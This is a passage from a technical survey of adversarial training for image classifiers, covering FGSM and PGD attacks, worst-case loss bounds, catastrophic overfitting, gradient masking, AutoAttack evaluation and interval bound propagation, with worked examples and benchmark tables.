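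An alteration $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. As with any weighted sum, the attacker does the most damage by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, here with $\delta_i=-\epsilon\,y\operatorname{sgn}(w_i)$. This lowers the margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\epsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

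FGSM finds this maximum exactly, because the margin is linear in the pixels. (The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues printed multiplies $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$, which is right only for $y=+1$. Both versions ignore the requirement that pixels stay between 0 and 1.)

For an image with 784 pixels, weights of $\pm0.01$, $\epsilon=0.25$ and a clean margin of 1.5, the clean loss is $\ln(1+e^{-1.5})\approx0.20$. The attack lowers the margin by $0.25\times784\times0.01=1.96$, to $-0.46$, so the model misclassifies the image and the loss rises to about 0.95.

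Suppose the attack is replaced with independent uniform noise between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ at each pixel. This noise has a standard deviation of $0.25/\sqrt3\approx0.144$, so each pixel typically moves the margin by about 0.00144, up or down. Most of these movements cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 28, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.04. The expected loss is still 0.20, and differs from the clean loss only in the fourth decimal place. The noise would have to move the margin by 37 standard deviations to cause a mistake, which has a probability below $10^{-99}$.

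With $n$ pixels and weights of equal size $|w|$, the ratio of the two shifts is

$$\frac{\epsilon\,n\,|w|}{\epsilon\,|w|\sqrt{n/3}}=\sqrt{3n}$$

This ratio is about 48.5 for 784 pixels. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, it is 672. Equal weights give the largest ratio, and a model that relied on a single pixel would have a ratio of only $\sqrt3$.

The result depends heavily on the noise being independent between pixels. Suppose a faulty sensor adds the attacker's pattern half the time and subtracts it the other half. Each pixel on its own moves up or down by 0.25 with equal probability, so its average change is zero. But the pixels move together, so the margin is either $-0.46$ or $3.46$, and the expected loss is about 0.49. An engineer who tested the model with independent noise would miss this fault, but the worst-case loss of 0.95 is still an upper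 bound on the expected loss it causes.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that nonlinear classifiers, like linear ones, resist random noise even when a worst-case alteration easily fools them, provided their decision boundaries don't curve too much. They also analysed a semi-random case, in which the attacker picks the worst alteration from a randomly chosen subspace. Their results move from the random case to the worst case as the dimension of that subspace grows.

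### Training on noise instead of attacks

Adding uniform noise to the training images would be a simpler way to lower the expected loss under that noise than adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and attacked them with FGSM.

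| Training | Error on FGSM examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at each pixel | 86.2% |
| Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ | 90.4% |
| Adversarial, with FGSM | 17.9% |

Training on noise gave almost no protection against the attack, and the networks trained this way were about 97% to 98% confident in their answers. The 17.9% figure is probably too favourable, because the network was tested on the same attack it was trained on, but the difference from 86% is too large to dismiss.

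The experiment counts against the narrow claim about uniform noise. Directly lowering the expected noisy loss doesn't produce the robustness that adversarial training does, so lowering that loss can't be why adversarial training works against attacks.

Minimising a loose bound can also increase the expected loss under noise, even when that is the loss the learner cares about. In the logistic example, if we halve all the weights and the constant $b$, the clean margin falls to 0.75 and the attack lowers it by only 0.98. The worst-case loss then falls from 0.95 to 0.81, but the expected loss under uniform noise rises from 0.20 to 0.39. If the learner could only rescale the model, the worst-case loss on this image would be lowest at a scale of zero. The model would then ignore the image and give each class a probability of one half, so its loss would be 0.69 with or without an attack, more than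 three times the original expected loss.

Trained networks usually do better than this. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven data sets. It measured how often a prediction stays correct under random alterations and how well it withstands attacks. In most cases adversarial training improved both, and it often beat methods designed for random alterations. Those methods were weaker against attacks. The inequality would lead one to expect this pattern, because a low worst-case loss guarantees a low noisy loss, but not the reverse.

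Goodfellow and colleagues also connected attacks with noise, by comparing adversarial training to picking out hard examples. Among all the noisy versions of an image, the learner trains only on those that are very hard to classify. On this account, the training helps because it selects these rare examples, which random sampling would almost never find.

Some objectives fall between the average and the maximum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the worst-case approach conservative and proposes that a model should withstand all but a small proportion of alterations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) also seeks a balance between the average and worst cases, citing evidence that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy.

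Zhang and colleagues describe objectives of this kind, including conditional value-at-risk, which averages the loss over the worst share of random alterations. With a share of 100% it equals the expected noisy loss, and as the share shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst-case loss, though very slowly in high dimensions. In the logistic example, the average loss over the worst 1% of uniform noise is about 0.22, far below the worst-case loss of 0.95. So a model can withstand nearly all random alterations and still be easy to attack.

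### Adversarial training as regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that aims to lower the error on new data, usually by discouraging a close fit to the training set. A common form is the L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss. The adversarial loss for logistic regression contains the same $\|w\|_1$, but inside the exponential:

$$\text{L1 penalty: }\;\ln(1+e^{-m})+\lambda\|w\|_1\qquad\quad\text{adversarial: }\;\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

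This makes a large difference on images that the model already classifies confidently. With the numbers from the example and $\lambda=\epsilon$, so that both methods use the value 1.96:

| Clean margin | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Loss with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-5$ | 5.01 | 6.96 | 6.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 1.96 |

At a margin of 10, the attack has little effect, and the adversarial loss is close to zero. The L1 penalty is still 1.96, so training keeps shrinking the weights. On a badly misclassified image, the two methods give almost the same loss. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore warned that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already fits its training data poorly.

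When $\lambda=\epsilon$, the L1 loss is at least as large as the adversarial loss, because raising the exponent never raises the loss by more than the same amount. The L1 penalty overestimates the attacker even more for larger models. With several classes, it treats each class score as if the attacker could alter the image separately for it, although the attacker must use one altered image for all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with $\epsilon=0.25$. An L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller, was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but didn't improve it.

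Linear regression with squared loss gives a similar formula. If $r$ is the prediction error on clean data and $\beta$ holds the coefficients, the worst-case loss is $(|r|+\epsilon\|\beta\|_1)^2$. According to *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022), training on this loss resembles the lasso (linear regression with an L1 penalty) and also sets many coefficients to zero. When the model has enough coefficients to fit the data exactly, adversarial training returns the exact fit with the smallest norm for every $\epsilon$ below some threshold, whereas the lasso only approaches that fit as its penalty goes to zero. A practical advantage, according to *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), is that a user may be able to set $\epsilon$ without knowing how noisy the data are.

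The early evidence that adversarial training lowers the ordinary error of neural networks came from MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that it reduced the test error of a maxout network from 0.94% to 0.84%. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so this means ten more images classified correctly, which could be chance. The result was clearer for a larger network that overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14% under ordinary training. With adversarial training, its average error over five runs was 0.78%, although they had also changed the rule for when to stop training.

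### The cost in clean accuracy

On harder images, adversarial training instead lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Even on MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.8%.

Later methods have reduced the cost without removing it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected clean accuracies for 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared them with ordinary models. For some of them Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture:

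| Data set and limit | Models with an exact match | Mean change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | −14.0 points |

These gaps only roughly estimate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel used published figures and didn't retrain the models, so the gaps also reflect differences in training recipes and amount of data. Still, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because only two robust models beat their matched baseline, each by about 0.4 percentage points.

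The upper bound is consistent with both results, because it limits how high the clean loss can be without implying that the clean loss will fall. Ordinary training minimises the clean loss directly, so with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, adversarial training could at best do equally well. It can reach a lower clean loss on new data only when ordinary training overfits a limited sample, as happened with the larger MNIST network. Adversarial training can also overfit. Zhang and colleagues found that it left a larger gap between performance on training data and on new data than training on random alterations did.

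A model from *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how adversarial training can reduce accuracy. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. One strong feature has mean $y$, and many weak features have mean $0.01y$. Every feature also has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. If there are 30,000 weak features, each is nearly useless alone, but together they carry more information about the label than the strong one. The best ordinary classifier uses all the features, strong and weak, and is right 97.7% of the time.

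An attacker who can change each feature by 0.02 reverses the average sign of every weak feature, and the accuracy of this classifier drops to about 16%. The best linear classifier under attack ignores the weak features and scores 83.6% under attack and 84.1% on clean data. Ignoring them lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points, because they are informative when no attacker reverses them.

This drop in clean accuracy isn't inevitable. If the worst-case error reaches zero, the clean error must be zero too. By Pydi and Jog's formula, this is possible for two equally common classes whenever inputs from different classes are always more than $2\epsilon$ apart. The two errors can conflict only when the worst-case error can't reach zero, either because the classes are too close or because the available models aren't flexible enough. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case of the second problem,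 in which small networks that could learn to classify clean images accurately predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD, much like the logistic model that did best by ignoring its input.

Part of the drop in clean accuracy may come from using a looser bound than necessary. Cross-entropy at the worst alteration is a surrogate for the robust error, and it keeps growing after the model has made a mistake. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) derives a tighter bound. When an allowed alteration causes a misclassification, the method trains on a low-loss alteration that the model still misclassifies by a small margin, instead of searching for the highest loss. In tests by Tao and colleagues on CIFAR-10, this method had a clean accuracy of 87.4%, compared with 85.2% for PGD training. This recovers only a small part of the gap to the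 94.6% of ordinary training.

### Worst cases over nearby distributions

So far the perturbation set has limited changes to each input separately. Distributionally robust optimisation instead limits how far the whole data distribution may move, and the learner minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions within that limit. This extends the bound to cases where future data come from a slightly different source than the training data.

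The Wasserstein distance is the usual measure of how far a distribution has moved. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the distance is the lowest average cost of reshaping one pile into the other, where moving a grain from $x$ to $x'$ has cost $c(x',x)$ and changing its label has infinite cost.

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proves that the worst-case loss over distributions is at least as high as the ordinary worst-case loss. If every input moves by at most $\epsilon$, the average movement is also at most $\epsilon$, so the distributional attacker can make any change the ordinary attacker can. The distributional attacker can also move some inputs further than others. With ten images and a limit of 0.01 on the average squared distance, the ordinary attacker can move each image by at most 0.1, while the distributional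 attacker can leave nine alone and move the tenth by about 0.32. The two worst cases are equal only if the distance between distributions is measured by the largest movement instead of an average.

For logistic regression, measure the distance an image moves by the largest change to any pixel, let the average distance be at most $\epsilon$, and ignore the limits on pixel values. The distributional worst case is then exactly the clean loss plus the L1 penalty $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. It can't be higher, because moving an image by a distance $t$ raises its loss by at most $t\|w\|_1$, and an attacker can get arbitrarily close to it by moving a tiny share of the images extremely far. The L1 penalty therefore guards against a stronger and less realistic attacker than adversarial training does, which explains why the earlier example gave 2.16 for the penalty and 0.95 for adversarial training.

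Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) pointed out in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that such exact translations into penalties exist only for a limited class of convex losses. Staib and Jegelka (2019) gave an approximate translation in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, where a different distance between distributions leads to a penalty on the size of the model in a function space.

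For neural networks, Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a price $\gamma$ for each unit of movement. The loss at one input becomes

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}$$

and for every $\gamma\ge0$ and every distribution $P$ within distance $\rho$ of the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\phi_\gamma]$$

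The bound holds because the loss at an input moved from $x$ to $x'$ is at most $\phi_\gamma$ at $x$ plus the penalty for the move, and the average penalty is at most $\gamma\rho$. Minimising the right side over $\gamma$ makes it equal to the worst-case expected loss over the allowed distributions.

The penalty for moving an example also makes the attacker's problem easier. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the penalty curves more strongly than the loss. The loss minus the penalty then has a single peak, which gradient steps find. For networks with ReLU units, which aren't smooth, finding the worst case is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Sinha and colleagues therefore used smooth units. In their main MNIST experiment, the condition for a single peak held for 98% of the training images.

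They also proved a version for new data. With high probability, the expected loss under every distribution near the true one is at most the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the training set, plus $\gamma\rho$, plus a correction for the limited sample. They conceded that the correction may be too large for practical use in security. A given test set needs no correction because the inequality applies directly to its images.

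The guarantee covers only small alterations, since a large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small budget. In that range the method matched or beat FGSM and PGD training on MNIST. With large budgets the single peak disappears, so the guarantee no longer holds, and the method did worse than the alternatives.

Staib and Jegelka used the distributional view to ask why robustness on the training set should carry over to new data. If the true distribution lies within $\epsilon_1$ of the training set and the learner trains with a distributional budget of $\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$, then the learner's worst-case loss bounds the loss on the true distribution, even after an attacker moves each new input by up to $\epsilon_2$. The argument requires a small $\epsilon_1$, but a new photograph typically differs from every training photograph by much more than 8/255 at some pixel, so the budget required for images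 would be far larger than the usual ones.

Their experiments on MNIST gave little support for the stronger bound. Ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step attack had the lowest error under attack, ahead of all the distributional methods. Staib and Jegelka suggested that their algorithms may not have found the optimum, or that a model trained against the stronger attacker may have a higher loss against the weaker one.

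### A bound for altered training data

Adversarial training is normally a defence against evasion, but Tao and colleagues found a form of the bound that covers one kind of poisoning. The poisoner slightly alters the training images, keeps their correct labels, and wants the resulting model to fail on clean images. Let $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ be the altered distribution, with each input at most $\epsilon$ from its original. Then, for any classifier,

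$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

If the altered image is within $\epsilon$ of the original, then the original is within $\epsilon$ of the altered image. Adversarial training takes the maximum loss over all points within $\epsilon$ of the altered image, so the loss on the original can't exceed that maximum. Adversarial training therefore bounds the loss on the original image without needing access to it.

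Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. The poisoner either gave each image its own misleading alteration or added a single pattern, computed or random, to all images of a class. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images.

| Training | Clean training data | Separate alterations | Computed class patterns | Random class patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6% | 15.7% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
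| With uniform noise | 94.3% | 17.3% | 10.5% | 27.6% |
| With PGD attacks | 85.2% | 84.2% | 86.4% | 84.6% |

An ordinary network learns to recognise the added pattern and can only guess when test images lack it. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about nine points if nobody has tampered with the data and raises it by about 70 if someone has. Uniform noise again does little, because it almost never undoes the poisoner's pattern.

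The model with weak features shows the same pattern. If the poisoner shifts the mean of every weak feature from $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$, ordinary training produces a classifier that uses these features with the wrong sign and gets about 16% accuracy on clean data. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.02 produces one that ignores them and gets 84.1%. If the poisoner instead exaggerates the means to $0.03y$, ordinary training still gets 97.1%.

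In this setting the bound largely explains the result, because it applies to the exact quantity that training is meant to lower. The bound depends on the choice of perturbation set. Tao and colleagues showed this with images that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where ordinarily trained networks use only the digit. An earlier attempt to fix this with adversarial training allowed changes of up to 0.3 everywhere in the image, and failed. Tao and colleagues let the digit change completely and kept the photograph fixed. One of their networks then classified 91.2% of images correctly with the digits randomised, compared with 49.1% after ordinary training.

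The theorem also requires the learner's limit to be at least as large as the poisoner's, but somewhat smaller limits worked better in practice. On poisoned CIFAR-10 images, Tao and colleagues set the poisoner's limit at the standard 0.5, measured by Euclidean length, and got the best accuracy when the learner's limit was between about 0.1 and 0.4, depending on the attack. At those settings the clean image may lie outside the learner's perturbation set, so the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, and something else must also contribute to the defence's success.

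## Whether the attacks found in training reach the worst case

A training loop has only the loss at the alteration $\hat\delta$ that its attack found, and this is at most the worst-case loss:

$$L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The worst-case loss is an upper bound on expected loss, but adversarial training minimises the loss under the attacks it finds, which is only a lower estimate of the worst case. If an attack reaches a loss of 0.1, the worst-case loss is at least 0.1, but a better attack might reach 2.

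### A small network that defeats FGSM

A network with two pixels and two hidden neurons is enough to show the gap. Both pixels are 0.5, and the attacker can change each by at most 0.1. The neurons and the margin are

$$h_1=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad m=0.35-h_1-h_2$$

and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, as in logistic regression. On the clean image both neurons output 0, so the margin is 0.35 and the loss is 0.53. The attacker's best move is to raise $x_1$ to 0.6. The two neurons then add up to 0.2 for every allowed value of $x_2$, the margin falls to 0.15 and the loss rises to 0.62.

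FGSM misses this because both neurons are exactly at the kink of the ReLU, where standard software sets the slope to zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and FGSM returns the clean image, whose loss is 0.53. The expected loss under uniform noise is about 0.56, so the FGSM loss isn't even an upper bound on the expected loss.

PGD with a random start does better, reaching the maximum from three quarters of the starting points. From the remaining quarter, where both neurons are off, the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. With ten random starts, the chance of missing the maximum is about one in a million.

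Training can lower the loss at $\hat\delta$ either by lowering the loss throughout the perturbation set or by changing the network so that the attack no longer finds the high losses. The training loss looks the same in both cases. In the game, a learner can therefore win against a weak attacker by making high-loss perturbations harder to find, without becoming robust.

### Restarting PGD from 100,000 points

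The best early evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum is an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. For each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set until the loss stopped rising. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the final losses fell in a narrow range without outliers.

The runs reached different peaks of the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped on the straight line between two of them. The box therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of nearly equal height, in which case it hardly matters which one the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much higher ones.

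They conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. If PGD reaches a peak from only one start in 100,000, the whole search on an image has about a 37% chance of missing it. All the runs used PGD, so peaks could also stay hidden in regions where the gradients lead it in the wrong direction, however many times it restarts. The search also covered only ten images, which is a small sample.

Their attacks on whole test sets give a second measure of the gap. The table shows the accuracy of their adversarially trained networks from 2017.

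| Attack | MNIST, limit 0.3 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 steps on MNIST, 7 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps and 20 starts on MNIST, 20 steps on CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 45.8% |

On MNIST, the stronger attack raised the error by more than half, from 6.8% to 10.7%. This can happen even when the losses are tightly clustered, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the prediction for an image near the decision boundary.

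Much stronger attacks came later, but they lowered the CIFAR-10 figure only a little further. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a network from the same paper with a clean accuracy of 87.1% and a robust accuracy of 44.0%. Robust accuracy measured with the training attack was therefore at least six points too high. This is good evidence that, for networks trained with PGD at the usual limits, the gap between the training attack and the worst case is modest.

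A better search during training can still produce a more robust network, especially when the perturbation set has an awkward shape. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, let the attacker choose whether to limit the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, or the sum of absolute changes. Earlier methods ran a separate PGD attack for each limit. Maini and colleagues tried a step of each kind at every iteration and kept the one that gave the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 47.0% of images correctly under attacks of all three kinds, compared with 40.6% for earlier approaches.

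### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM takes much less computation than PGD, so researchers have repeatedly tried to train with it. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large $\epsilon$ had no robustness against PGD. They attributed this to label leaking, in which a network learns to recognise the alteration and infer the label from it. This can happen because FGSM computes its direction from the true label and produces a very restricted set of alterations. When $\epsilon$ is small, the loss is often close to linear across the box, and FGSM finds nearly the same alterations as PGD.

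Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a small change could make FGSM training work: starting each FGSM step from a random point in the box instead of the original image. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
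| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

FGSM training took about 12 minutes and PGD training about 69. But two of the four FGSM networks had no robustness left, although their clean accuracy was still high. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Stopping training early preserved some robustness but lowered clean accuracy. With early stopping, the network trained on attacks that started from the original image had 38.9% accuracy under PGD and 71.1% clean accuracy.

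A random start might help because it gives the network more varied attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the benefit to smaller alterations, because FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance. A full step of $\epsilon$ from a uniformly random start, clipped to the box, leaves a pixel about $0.75\epsilon$ from its original value on average. A step of $2\epsilon$, the 16/255 setting that failed in the table, always leaves it at the limit of $\epsilon$.

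If this explanation is right, a random start should stop helping once $\epsilon$ is large enough, and the evidence supports this. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, the same paper reports an accuracy under PGD of 22.2% after random-start FGSM training and 30.7% after PGD training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares PGD training with N-FGSM, a later single-step method that also adds random noise. On CIFAR-100, the two have similar accuracy at 8/255, with 22.7% for N-FGSM and 23.8% for PGD, but at 32/255 accuracy falls to 0.0% for N-FGSM and 4.1% for PGD.

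Longer training also brings the failure back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in much finer detail by saving an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00 over the same interval, so FGSM was now moving images in a direction unrelated to the high losses. Three-step PGD also failed to reveal the collapse and gave a robust accuracy of 86%.

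Pan then measured how much the training loss reflected this. A running average of the weights had kept its robustness, so he moved in a straight line from those averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the line, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three quarters. When training minimises a lower estimate of the worst-case loss, that estimate can stay nearly constant while the true worst case becomes far worse.

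His remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under ten-step PGD drops on held-out images. He applied it to a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and no run collapsed with the reset. The remedy still needs a stronger attack to detect the failure, so it reduces the use of PGD without eliminating it.

### Attacks that stop too early

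PGD can also fail, because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes more confident, and rounding can reduce it to exactly zero. Suppose the score of the true class is 200 above every other score. The other classes then have probabilities near $e^{-200}\approx10^{-87}$, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds the probability of the true class to 1 and the gradient to 0, and PGD stays where it is. Dividing all the scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing any prediction.

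Gradient masking occurs when a network is still vulnerable but its gradients no longer lead to the vulnerable points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this flaw in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every gradient entry in the original network was zero, so PGD was ineffective against it. Rescaling the scores gave a much more accurate measurement of the network's robustness.

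Croce and Hein also objected to PGD's fixed step size and combined four attacks into a standard suite called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step, halve it when progress stalls, and continue from the best point so far. The third looks for the smallest alteration that changes the prediction. The last is a random search that uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

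They ran the suite on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For all but two, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. Changing the loss that the attack maximises improved the attack more than better step sizes did. Over 43 networks, better step sizes lowered average accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0%, and changing the loss lowered it to 48.5%.

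Some of the defences had almost no robustness. RobustBench still lists four published defences that classify less than 2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, though all four have a clean accuracy near 90%.

AutoAttack doesn't reach the maximum either. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of its attacks for more steps than the default on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 larger photographs. The attacks often found their best alteration after the default limit, and for some images 500 or 1,000 steps may still have been too few. They also proposed a solver that checks whether it has reached a stationary point. This check detects a search that stopped too early, but a stationary point can still be a local maximum below the worst case.

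RobustBench therefore also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For most adversarially trained networks without unusual components, this figure is within about a tenth of a point of the AutoAttack figure. The exceptions on the CIFAR-10 board and the RobustBench board for CIFAR-100 include these:

| Defence | Data set | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 73.1% |
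| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 64.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 7.4% |

Each of these defences adds a component that gradient attacks may handle badly. MeanSparse, for example, removes small variations in a trained network's features, and the stronger attack replaced that operation with a smoother one when it computed gradients. For the neural ODE defence, adding alterations computed on the underlying network without the extra block was enough.

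### The best CIFAR-10 accuracy in 2026

In April 2026, a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) had the highest accuracy on RobustBench under the best known attack. With a limit of 8/255, it classifies 73.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack and 93.7% without an attack. Its training used 300 million synthetic images in addition to the original data. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores almost 30 points lower under AutoAttack, and the 98 robust networks that Bunzel collected for this setting average 53.4%.

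Some sources report higher figures. Bunzel gives 75.3% for MeanSparse, which is its AutoAttack result before the stronger attack reduced it to 73.1%. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 75.0% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 95.8%. Their network uses a different architecture and also trains on synthetic images. It was not on the April leaderboard, so the result is their own measurement. It may well hold up, since their method is ordinary adversarial training and later attacks have rarely reduced the accuracy of such networks by much.

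*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.6% for a randomised classifier that uses no adversarial training. The test was a variant of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. This figure deserves more caution because masked gradients have often made other kinds of defence look successful when they were not, and because an attacker who can try repeatedly does more damage to a randomised classifier.

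Small differences in testing also matter at this level. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which likewise ranks the Bartoldson network first, tests on a quarter of the images and omits one of the four attacks. Its accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. The safest figure to quote is therefore 73.7%, but this is still only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy. Known attacks succeed on about 26% of the images, and nobody has proved that no attack would succeed on the rest.

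### Interval bounds

To restore the upper bound, the learner can replace the inner maximum with a computable quantity $U(\theta,x,y)$ that is never below it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\le\;U(\theta,x,y)$$

Minimising $U$ is called certified training. The resulting value of $U$ is an upper bound on the expected loss under every noise distribution $q$ on the perturbation set, even if no attack finds the maximum loss.

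Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute such a $U$. It calculates a lowest and a highest possible value for every neuron, one layer at a time. In the two-neuron network, each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the calculation goes as follows:

1. The sum $x_1+x_2-1$ is lowest when both pixels are 0.4 and highest when both are 0.6, so it lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.
2. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is lowest at $0.4-0.6$ and highest at $0.6-0.4$, so it also lies between $-0.2$ and $0.2$.
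3. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
4. The margin is lowest when both neurons are at their highest, which gives $0.35-0.2-0.2=-0.05$.

The loss is therefore at most $\ln(1+e^{0.05})\approx0.72$. This bound is above $\ln2\approx0.69$, so it doesn't prove that the prediction is safe. But the true worst-case loss is 0.62, so no allowed alteration changes the prediction.

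The error enters in step 4. The first neuron reaches 0.2 only if $x_2$ is 0.6, and the second only if $x_2$ is 0.4. Intervals don't record which pixel values produced each extreme, so the calculation allows both at once. In effect, the learner trains against an imaginary attacker who can set every neuron separately. In a deep network this error occurs at every layer, and the intervals for an ordinarily trained network usually become far too wide to prove anything.

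For a general layer with weight matrix $W$ and constants $b$, let $c$ hold the midpoints of the input intervals and $r$ half their widths. The output intervals are then

$$Wc+b\;\pm\;|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The cost is about that of two ordinary passes through the network. With more than two classes, the method computes a lowest possible margin over each wrong class and inserts all of these margins into the cross-entropy. The result depends on the weights through simple operations, so gradient descent can minimise it like any other loss.

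### The convex relaxation of Wong and Kolter

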